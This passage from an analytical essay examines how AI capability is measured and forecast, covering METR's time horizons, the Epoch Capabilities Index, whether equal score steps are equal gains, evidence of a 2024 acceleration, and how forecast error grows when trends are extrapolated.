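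To illustrate why the two jumps differ with invented numbers, suppose difficulty rises by 0.5 units between 3 and 30 minutes, and by 2 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Under the basic logistic formula, a system with a 3-minute horizon already solves 38% of the 30-minute tasks, which is most of the way to the 50% that defines a 30-minute horizon. A system with a 30-minute horizon solves only 12% of the 5-hour tasks.

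The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024). Most of that tenfold rise falls within the flat stretch, so it probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. The rise from o1 to Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026, lies entirely above that stretch.

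To test whether the spline predicts better, Nguyen and Fithian hid about a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted their models to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. Both models outperformed a straight-line version on all 12 measures. This was a fair comparison, because the straight-line version had already outperformed METR's method on 11 of the 12. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction matters less for the leading systems of 2026. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

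They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, this plot was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. METR may therefore have been charting a general ability at software tasks, with labels in minutes that are somewhat wrong in places. The match doesn't show whether equal steps in that ability are equal gains.

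Nguyen and Fithian end up with five questions to ask about any scale that measures AI in an outside unit such as human time:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work we care about?
2. Are one number for ability and one for difficulty enough to predict success?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, does it capture what we want to know, and are the measurements good?
4. Does human time predict which tasks AI systems will fail?
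5. Does the relationship between human time and difficulty stay the same along the whole scale?

They test only the last two and assume favourable answers to the others, which most of Witkin's criticisms concern. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes a person predicts AI success well overall, apart from the flat stretch. It did not predict success well when METR tried tasks that involved understanding videos. Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, found that it was also a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon is hard to interpret in such fields because longer tasks there aren't reliably harder.

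### The top of the scale

To measure a system's horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and others that it can't. It began to run out of the second kind in early 2026. METR based its first horizons mostly on tasks that took its contractors eight hours or less. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none was longer than 30 hours.

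The margins of error grew as the leading systems approached this limit. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remaining tasks could show where its ability ended. Its estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

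The choice of fitting method also began to matter more. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that it had mistakenly included in its fitting procedure. The penalty had made the curves too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon, and most gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's own curve.

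Because the human times contain errors, the tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose times are too high. METR estimates that correcting for this might reduce the leading systems' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Counting failed human attempts pushes the horizons up by a similar amount, so it isn't clear that the published figures are too high overall. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of this, often a factor of two in each direction.

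When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some people said the model had "broken" the chart. The cognitive scientist Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at 50% success, and that there was plenty of room left at 80%. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, which supports Marcus because it is well within the range of the tasks. But the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because METR calculates it from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon. Alternative curves also raise it by as much as 100% for recent models.

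*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much an estimate can change when hard tasks are missing. It measures how well the model answers when it can't write out its reasoning first. The test suite had few long tasks, and the fitted curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with lengths of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail all of them, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

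### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models remain weaker on the open-ended tasks that need judgement.

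*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand report citing the news site The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, shorter than the six to seven months that METR's January note gave for the long-run trend.

If a working week is about 40 hours, this horizon is longer than any task in the previous suite, so the figure must depend heavily on the new tasks and their human times. Newsroom America describes those times as estimates. In the previous suite, a fifth of expert estimates were off by more than a factor of four, and estimates for week-long tasks are unlikely to be more accurate. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the nearly straight relationship between log time and difficulty may not continue beyond 30 hours. The longer tasks could include another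 flat stretch, where a small improvement in ability would raise horizons quickly, or a steep one, where horizons would stall.

The unit is also harder to interpret for very long tasks. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and regular feedback, but the tasks behind METR's earlier horizons were self-contained and included no conversation with a person. In the January note, METR's author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets normal feedback from a manager for three years, or could do that person's job entirely alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks that would distinguish the two.

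## Deciding whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains in capability

AI progress over the same few years looks explosive when measured by METR's time horizons and steady when measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizons curve sharply upwards when plotted in minutes on a linear scale. The best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year according to Epoch AI.

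Progress is linear if equal periods bring equal gains, and accelerating if later gains are larger than earlier ones. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30. If the scores only rank the models, we could just as well label them 10, 20 and 40, or 10, 20 and 25. Progress across the same three models would then appear to accelerate or slow down. We can therefore describe growth in capability as linear or accelerating only if the scores form an interval scale, at least roughly, meaning that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

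### How the ECI equation spaces the scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind the index:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left side is the share of benchmark *b* that model *m* gets right. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope. The link function σ is the same logistic curve that METR uses.

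Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The index's unit is as arbitrary as its zero, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves all predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these choices are arbitrary, the scores can't show that one model is "twice as capable" as another. Differences between scores can still be compared, as they can in Celsius, which also has an arbitrary zero and unit.

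The choice of curve matters more. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve places scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% one unit apart. If capability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the three steps would be 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, and the last gain would be less than a third of the first. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted held-back scores about equally well. We therefore can't tell from the data which spacing is right.

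Switching curves would probably change the overall trend less than this example suggests. Most models have scores on several benchmarks, so a gain that falls on the flat part of one curve often falls on the steep part of another. Small differences between models with similar scores depend more on the choice of curve.

A stronger assumption is that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Take any function *g* that always increases, and replace each capability C with C′ = *g*(C) and each difficulty D with D′ = *g*(D). We can then undo *g* inside the curves:

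score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*g*⁻¹(C′_m) − *g*⁻¹(D′_b)))

Rescaling ECI with an increasing function *g* leaves every predicted score the same, as long as each benchmark's curve is adjusted to match. For example, suppose *g* equals 1 at an ECI of 130 and doubles every five points. An ECI of 135 becomes 2, 140 becomes 4, and 150 becomes 16, so a steady rise in ECI becomes exponential growth on the new scale. The benchmarks no longer share one curve shape on that scale, but it isn't obvious why a geography game and a programming test should share one.

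### The same progress in points and in minutes

The invented scale is close to a real one. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to the relationship:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is in the framework's original units, in which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The fit has an R² of 0.85, so an exponential function of ECI scores approximates METR's curve fairly well.

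Whether two gains on METR's tasks look equal depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists average scores of 36% for GPT-4, 56% for o1 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the two steps are nearly equal. The version of METR's figures it uses gives these models time horizons of about 5, 39 and 289 minutes. Each step multiplies the horizon by about seven, but measured in minutes, the second step is more than seven times as large as the first.

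The ECI line and the time-horizon curve use much the same data, how much of a set of tests each model passes, and differ mainly in how they space the scores on the vertical axis. Other spacings would keep the models in the same order and fit the same results. Nobody has shown that any of these scales is proportional to capability, so we can't tell from the charts whether capability itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

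A single update shows how much depends on the axis. METR's revised figures put the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks later. If capability is proportional to minutes, the gain of 426 minutes is larger than everything that AI had achieved up to and including Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of minutes, the gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 in 2019 and Opus 4.5. A square root gives something in between:

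| If capability is proportional to | Gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Share of the whole rise since GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 426 | 59% |
| Square root of minutes | 9.7 | 36% |
| Logarithm of minutes (base 2) | 1.3 | 9% |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a very wide margin of error, so the shares are very imprecise. But a better estimate wouldn't help us choose which row to use.

The first row seems hard to believe, and the way psychologists model working time is a reason to prefer logarithms. They often model the logarithm of the time a person takes on a problem as the problem's difficulty minus the person's ability, so time grows exponentially with difficulty. If a student needs a month for something an expert does in an hour, we'd hesitate to call the expert hundreds of times more capable. On this view, exponential growth in horizons partly reflects how human working time grows with difficulty,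 and steady growth in AI ability would be enough to produce it.

Employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. That makes minutes a rough measure of economic value, though we can also measure that value directly in money. The logarithm of task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since Nguyen and Fithian found that AI systems have hardly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones.

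### The same problem in human testing

Psychologists have long argued about whether equal steps on a test scale are equal differences in ability. On an IQ test, the step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test designers chose to fit the scores to a bell curve. In percentiles, the first step runs from 50 to 84 and the second only from 97.7 to 99.9. Both scales put people in the same order, and the test results don't show which one spaces them correctly.

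The psychologist Joel Michell made this into a general objection to psychological measurement. We can check that length is a quantity by laying rods end to end and seeing whether their lengths add up. Michell argues that psychologists have mostly assumed that abilities are quantities too, then built procedures for assigning numbers to them. A model that fits the test answers well doesn't justify the assumption if other models with different spacing would fit equally well.

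Physicists once had this problem with temperature and solved it. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same proportion, so equal steps on a mercury thermometer weren't quite equal on an alcohol one. Physicists eventually used a theory of heat to find a scale that doesn't depend on the liquid. There is no comparable theory of AI capability, and the existing measures disagree far more than the two thermometers did.

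The closest human parallel to the ECI is vertical scaling, which places school tests for different grades on one scale. Eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same mathematics test, so researchers give neighbouring grades some questions in common and link the tests one grade at a time. The method they choose can determine whether children's yearly gains seem to shrink or grow with age. Since no single test covers the whole range well, researchers have little to check the result against.

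The ECI joins tests in the same way, but with much less data. A school test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They use one average for each benchmark, even for MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight without adding any questions. They also think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet.

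### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The uncertain spacing matters most for the claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a new record, and compared fitting their scores with one straight line and with two lines joined at a break. The best break was on 8 April 2024. The leading score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines did better than the single line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

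The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. The analysis also leaves out smooth exponential growth, which would speed up without any break.

Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the factor of two they required to count an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation, which seems right given that error rate.

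Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and comparing how well each curve predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Frequent releases can look like faster progress, but the conclusion held when Epoch AI adjusted for the number of releases. The fourth measure, built from the unusual machine-learning problems in WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

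This is better evidence, but the three measures that agree aren't independent. The mathematics index uses several benchmarks that are also part of the ECI, and all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming. Epoch AI points out that AI companies have deliberately targeted these subjects and that computers can check the answers automatically, which makes the subjects easy to train on. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

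The sceptical explanation is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Designers want benchmarks that distinguish between the current leading models, and many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. By one estimate, the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times those of the older ones, so the same gain in ability produces a larger rise in score.

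The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark, so it should correct for much of this. But the correction depends on the shared curve shape, and the fitting method pulls unusual slopes towards the others, which could leave some of the extra steepness in the models' scores. Changes in subject matter are harder to correct for. If the benchmarks shift towards what reasoning models do best, those models will score above the old trend even if their other abilities improve at the old rate.

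METR's suite similarly combines single-step tasks with longer ones. Suppose a system's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%. On a task with 20 such steps that must all go right, its success rate rises from 12% to 36%. In log-odds, the unit of the logistic curve, the gain on the 20-step task is nearly twice the gain on single steps. METR fits one slope per system across all its tasks, so steady progress on single steps could look like acceleration as systems move on to longer tasks.

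The WeirdML results don't settle which explanation is right. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on WeirdML's setting, in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. A sceptic can answer that WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so its results can't show a false acceleration caused by joining old and new tests. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

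In Epoch AI's later figures, non-reasoning models gained an average of 6 points a year, but very unevenly. Their best score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Training models to reason therefore can't fully explain the speedup. A change in the tests would produce this pattern, but so would other improvements in training. The flat year may also be partly noise, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130.

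Several analyses could help separate the explanations. Researchers could score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, or use a set of benchmarks with similar slopes that covers the years before and after the break. They could also have people rate how much multi-step reasoning each benchmark requires, then check whether the acceleration disappears after controlling for those ratings. Refitting the index with other curves would show how much the benchmarks' curves would have to differ in shape to create a false break.

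If modest changes like these made the acceleration disappear, that would be strong evidence against it. If it remained, we'd know more about progress on tests, but we'd still be assuming that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. For now, there is good evidence that models improved faster on mathematics and programming tests after 2024, but much weaker evidence that capability in general did, regardless of what has happened since October 2025.

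### Reasons to take the intervals seriously

Epoch AI argues that the index can be read as linear. In theory, it says, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means progress has sped up or slowed down. It adds that other things we care about, such as the time horizon, may not be linear in ECI points.

On any one benchmark, equal steps in ECI are equal gains in the sense that they multiply the odds of success by the same factor, provided that the logistic curve is right. But the factor depends on the benchmark. Ten points multiply the odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and by only about two on WeirdML.

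The Rasch model removes this difference by requiring every item to have the same slope. Two AI models with capabilities of 3 and 2 have log-odds of 3 − D and 2 − D of answering an item of difficulty D correctly, so their log-odds differ by 1 whatever D is. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on which items the researchers used, and equal steps have the same meaning throughout the scale.

Researchers could try to build an index like this from benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but they would have to discard many existing benchmarks, and the index would still measure only success on test items. Going from 9% to 50% and going from 99% to 99.9% both multiply the odds of success by about ten. A mathematician working on unsolved problems would probably value the first gain far more, while an airline wouldn't consider an autopilot that succeeded only half the time.

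Ho and colleagues also have evidence that the index doesn't depend heavily on which benchmarks they chose. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 of the original units a year, close to their main estimate of 0.55. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies had reported than on the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These checks make it more likely that the index measures something stable across tests, but they don't test whether equal steps on it are equal gains in capability, because every version used the same curve.

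### What a forecaster can still say

Any increasing transformation of the scale preserves the order of the models and the date on which a model first passed a given score. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro became the first model to score above 160 in Epoch AI's figures. Stretching the upper half of the scale would change the number 160 but not the model or the date. The main doubt about this milestone is measurement error, since the model's 90% interval starts at 159.

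We can also compare some gains without assuming that steps are equal. If one gain lies entirely within another, it is smaller however we space the scores. For example, the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro is smaller than the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. But we would need equal steps to compare the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

A forecaster can extrapolate a scale without believing that its steps are equal gains in capability. A straight line in ECI is useful if it keeps predicting the next ECI scores. But the choice of scale affects the forecast. Suppose the leading score is 140 one year and 150 the next. A straight line in ECI predicts 160 for the third year. On a scale that doubles every five ECI points, the same two scores are 4 and 16, so a straight line predicts 28, which is an ECI of only about 154. The forecaster should choose the scale on which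 straight lines have better predicted later results.

Naming the quantity that is growing also helps. METR can check the claim that the time horizon doubled, but the claim that AI became twice as capable adds an assumption that nobody has tested. A forecast that systems will pass the best human score on a particular test by 2028 means the same thing on all of these scales, but a forecast that they will then be twice as far above people as they are now depends on which scale is used.

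## Fitting a trend and stating how far it can be extended

Forecasters who extend a straight line through past scores need a separate reason to expect the next score to fall on it. They usually argue that other technologies have improved steadily for decades, that the resources going into AI are growing steadily, or that progress consists of so many separate improvements that their ups and downs average out.

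### Steady progress in other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well simple laws would have forecast the cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting.

Two of the simplest laws did well. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was slightly better over long periods, but the two were hard to tell apart because production of almost every technology had grown exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a fall per doubling is also a fall every three years, so both laws give the same forecast. A more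 complicated law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast badly.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies. Trends sometimes broke, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting useless. Over the longest forecast periods, progress was slightly slower than predicted. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

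These studies are some evidence that technological trends last, but they measure dollars per unit, not capability. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. That made sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't know whether the technology will still be improving in ten years. Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the most erratic, and METR's time horizon has grown faster than any of their 53 technologies improved.

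A forecaster can extrapolate AI capability by date or by the amount of computing power used. As long as computing power grows exponentially, both methods will give much the same answer, so their agreement is weak confirmation of the forecast. Moore's and Wright's laws are similar in this respect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

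### Growing inputs and many small improvements

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates how fast the inputs to AI are growing. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute".

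Investment seems the least likely of the three to keep growing at its past rate, because growth of 2.5 times a year compounds to about 9,500 times in a decade. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors continued, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year instead of 11.25. If the time horizon doubles whenever effective compute grows by some fixed factor, its doubling time would then lengthen from 131 days to about 211 days. A forecast based on the old rate would soon be badly wrong.

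The forecaster also has to estimate capability from computing power, usually with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's performance improves as its developers use more computing power. Genewein and colleagues say these laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but they cite cases where simple versions failed. They conclude that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, also count trends in computing power and scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. We can therefore forecast resources such as computing power with some confidence, but not the capability they will produce.

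The trend line may also be smooth because it is the sum of many S-curves. A new technique often brings small gains at first, then large ones, then hardly any. If researchers keep finding new techniques, and no single one contributes much, the total can rise steadily even though the gains from each technique level off. Genewein and colleagues think algorithms have improved in this way, mostly through many incremental changes.

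This argument only works if researchers keep finding new techniques, which past progress can't guarantee. It is also weaker when one technique accounts for much of the recent gain. Reasoning models have improved much faster than others, so the steep recent trend may depend heavily on a single S-curve.

We also can't see a ceiling from the early part of an S-curve. Suppose one quantity doubles every period forever, while another starts the same way but can never exceed 1,000. After five periods they are at 32 and 31, after eight at 256 and 204, and after twelve at 4,096 and 804. The gap after five periods is about 3%, far smaller than the margin of error on any time horizon.

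### What a forecaster has to assume

Anyone who extends a trend in AI capability relies on at least six assumptions and should state them:

1. The test keeps measuring the same thing. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with television sets, which became much better while the unit remained one television. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and again in November, so its oldest and newest horizons come from different tests.
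2. Inputs such as computing power, money and research effort keep growing as they did in the period used for the fit.
3. The choice of models doesn't bend the line. Most trends use only the models that set a record, and when scores are noisy, some records go to models that were lucky. Among two equally good models, the higher score will be too high by about 0.6 standard errors on average, and among ten by about 1.5. If companies release more models each year, the record will therefore rise a little even without real progress.
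4. No ceiling is near, either in the systems' ability or in the test. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.
5. Developers don't train systems to the test, or at least do so no more than they did before.
6. AI doesn't change the speed of its own development.

One of the main complaints in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical essay about METR's chart, is training to the test. Computer-scored tests consist of problems for which somebody already knows what a correct solution looks like. Developers can train models on this kind of problem, so according to the essay, models should be unusually good at whatever is easy to measure. But many important problems are hard partly because nobody knows in advance what would count as progress.

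A commenter replied that this would make the horizon too long at any given date without making the trend wrong, because METR had found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the slope, since if a model's horizon on real work is always a tenth of its horizon on the test, both will double at the same rate. But the slope would be wrong if developers had put a growing share of their effort into testable skills. METR's messier tasks are a limited check on this because they were still scored automatically.

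Commenters also compared the trend to scaling laws, which have predicted well although nobody derived them from first principles. The essay's author replied that scaling laws have more evidence behind them than the horizon trend does, and that neither is much help in predicting when AI will have abilities it lacks today.

Epoch AI warns that extrapolation leads to underestimates, mainly for tasks that AI can't do at all. It thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entries for question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation. If systems score close to zero on a test, a straight line may put success decades or even centuries away.

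For such tasks, Epoch AI prefers to start from the resources that produced the human brain. The computing power needed to discover an equally good learning algorithm could be anywhere between what people have already used and an upper limit on what evolution could have used. Assuming each power of ten in that range was equally likely, Epoch AI calculated in March 2025 that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 was more than 10%. This method avoids the problems of extrapolation but is no more precise, because the range covers at least 15 powers of ten.

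### A worked projection

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 is a convenient starting point for a projection. We can ask when the leading model will reach a working month, which is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). The number of doublings is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023. A doubling time of 207 days is in line with the long-run trend since 2019, which is six to seven months.

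The newest values, which Faisal reports second-hand, are a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days). If a working week is 40 hours, 2.1 doublings remain. The count starts in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, not November, when METR published its update, because METR plots each horizon at the model's release date.

| Doubling time | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
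|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 days (January 2027) | 184 days (March 2027) |
| 110 days | 416 days (March 2027) | 226 days (April 2027) |
| 131 days | 498 days (June 2027) | 270 days (May 2027) |
| 207 days | 786 days (April 2028) | 427 days (November 2027) |

In a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6, the choice of doubling time moves the date by about 15 months. The doubling times all come from METR's data and differ mostly because the fits include different years. A forecast that gives one date without stating those years leaves out the most important choice.

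The starting value is also uncertain, since Lee's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, a trend starting at 66 hours reaches a month after 175 days, in July 2026, while one starting at 5 hours takes 663 days. Astra's horizon was about a week two months after that July date, which suggests that Opus 4.6 was well below 66 hours, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

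ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human working times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling the projected date would move by about five months, whether the target was a month or a decade of work. An error in the doubling time would move the date more for targets that are further away.

### How the error grows with distance

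Farmer and Lafond's model shows how quickly a forecast becomes unreliable. Let *y* be the logarithm of the quantity we want to forecast. With base 2 and a time horizon, *y* rises by one with every doubling. The model is

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

In a random walk with drift, each step adds a constant drift μ and a random shock n_t with standard deviation σ. Shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good half-year, progress continues from the higher level. An ordinary regression line treats shocks as temporary and predicts a return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

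To forecast τ steps ahead, we take the latest value and add τ times the average of the last *m* steps. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of σ²τ. Our estimate of the drift is also off, with a variance of σ²/m, and because we multiply the drift by τ, this contributes σ²τ²/m. Together they give

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

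With six past steps, the standard error is 1.1σ for one step ahead, 2.1σ for three steps and 3.5σ for six.

Suppose that the best horizon has risen by an average of 1.5 doublings per half-year over the last three years, with σ equal to half a doubling. We'd forecast nine more doublings over the next three years, with a standard error of 1.7 doublings. The horizon could easily be three times the forecast or a third of it, or it could reach the forecast value seven months early or late. These numbers are invented, but METR's record is about this short if we use only recent models.

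The real error will probably be larger. We have to estimate σ from the same few steps, which multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or 5/3 when *m* is six. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, and when Farmer and Lafond left these runs out of their model, the squared errors in their data were about twice what the formula predicted. With both corrections, the standard error at six steps rises from 3.5σ to roughly 6σ.

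The formula also assumes that we know the past values exactly, but we don't for time horizons. The average past step depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. If the last value is too high, the forecast starts too high and also climbs too steeply. When *m* and τ are both six, an overestimate of one doubling today becomes an overestimate of two doublings, or a factor of four, by the end of the forecast. This is a good reason not to base a long forecast on a single record-setting model like Opus 4.6.

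A longer record helps if the rate of progress has stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more past data, up to the 16 steps they tested. METR's data since 2019 contain about 15 half-year steps, but a forecaster who uses them all must assume that progress didn't speed up in 2024. One who starts in 2024 avoids that assumption but has only about five steps.

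We can use the formula to set a rough limit on how far to extend the trend. When τ equals *m*, the accumulated shocks and the error in the drift contribute equally. Beyond that point the error in the drift dominates, and the forecast depends mostly on a slope we measured over a shorter period than the one we are predicting. The range can be wide even within this limit. Using data from 1977 to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

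### Whether growth must become faster than exponential

The projections so far are straight lines on a logarithmic axis, which represent exponential growth. Some forecasters argue that the line for time horizons must eventually bend upwards. A fully general AI could do any task that people can do, however long it takes them, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point before then.

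This seems right, but it doesn't tell us when the bend begins, which could be after decades of ordinary exponential growth. It also depends on how difficulty changes with task length. With steadily rising ability, the horizon can become infinite only if Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve levels off for good, so that beyond some point longer tasks are no harder. Once a system's ability exceeded this maximum difficulty, it would succeed more than half the time at every length. METR's tasks are far too short to show whether the curve levels off.

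Even a slight bend has a large effect over many doublings. Suppose that the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 355 days instead of 393, a difference that would be hard to notice in noisy data. Ten doublings take 853 days instead of 1,310. All the doublings that follow, without end, also fit into the first 1,310 days, because

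131 + 131 × 0.9 + 131 × 0.9² + … = 131 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,310

Steady growth takes the horizon from 12 hours to about six working years in ten doublings. By the end of that period, the accelerating version has reached infinity. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the same ten doublings take 2,088 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a parameter of this kind in its model of AI progress, though there is very little data for setting it. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the coding work of an AI company, from 2028 to 2050. Values that make each doubling slower can postpone the arrival indefinitely. In early 2026, assuming plain exponential growth gave a date of 2035, with everything else at one of the developers' own settings.

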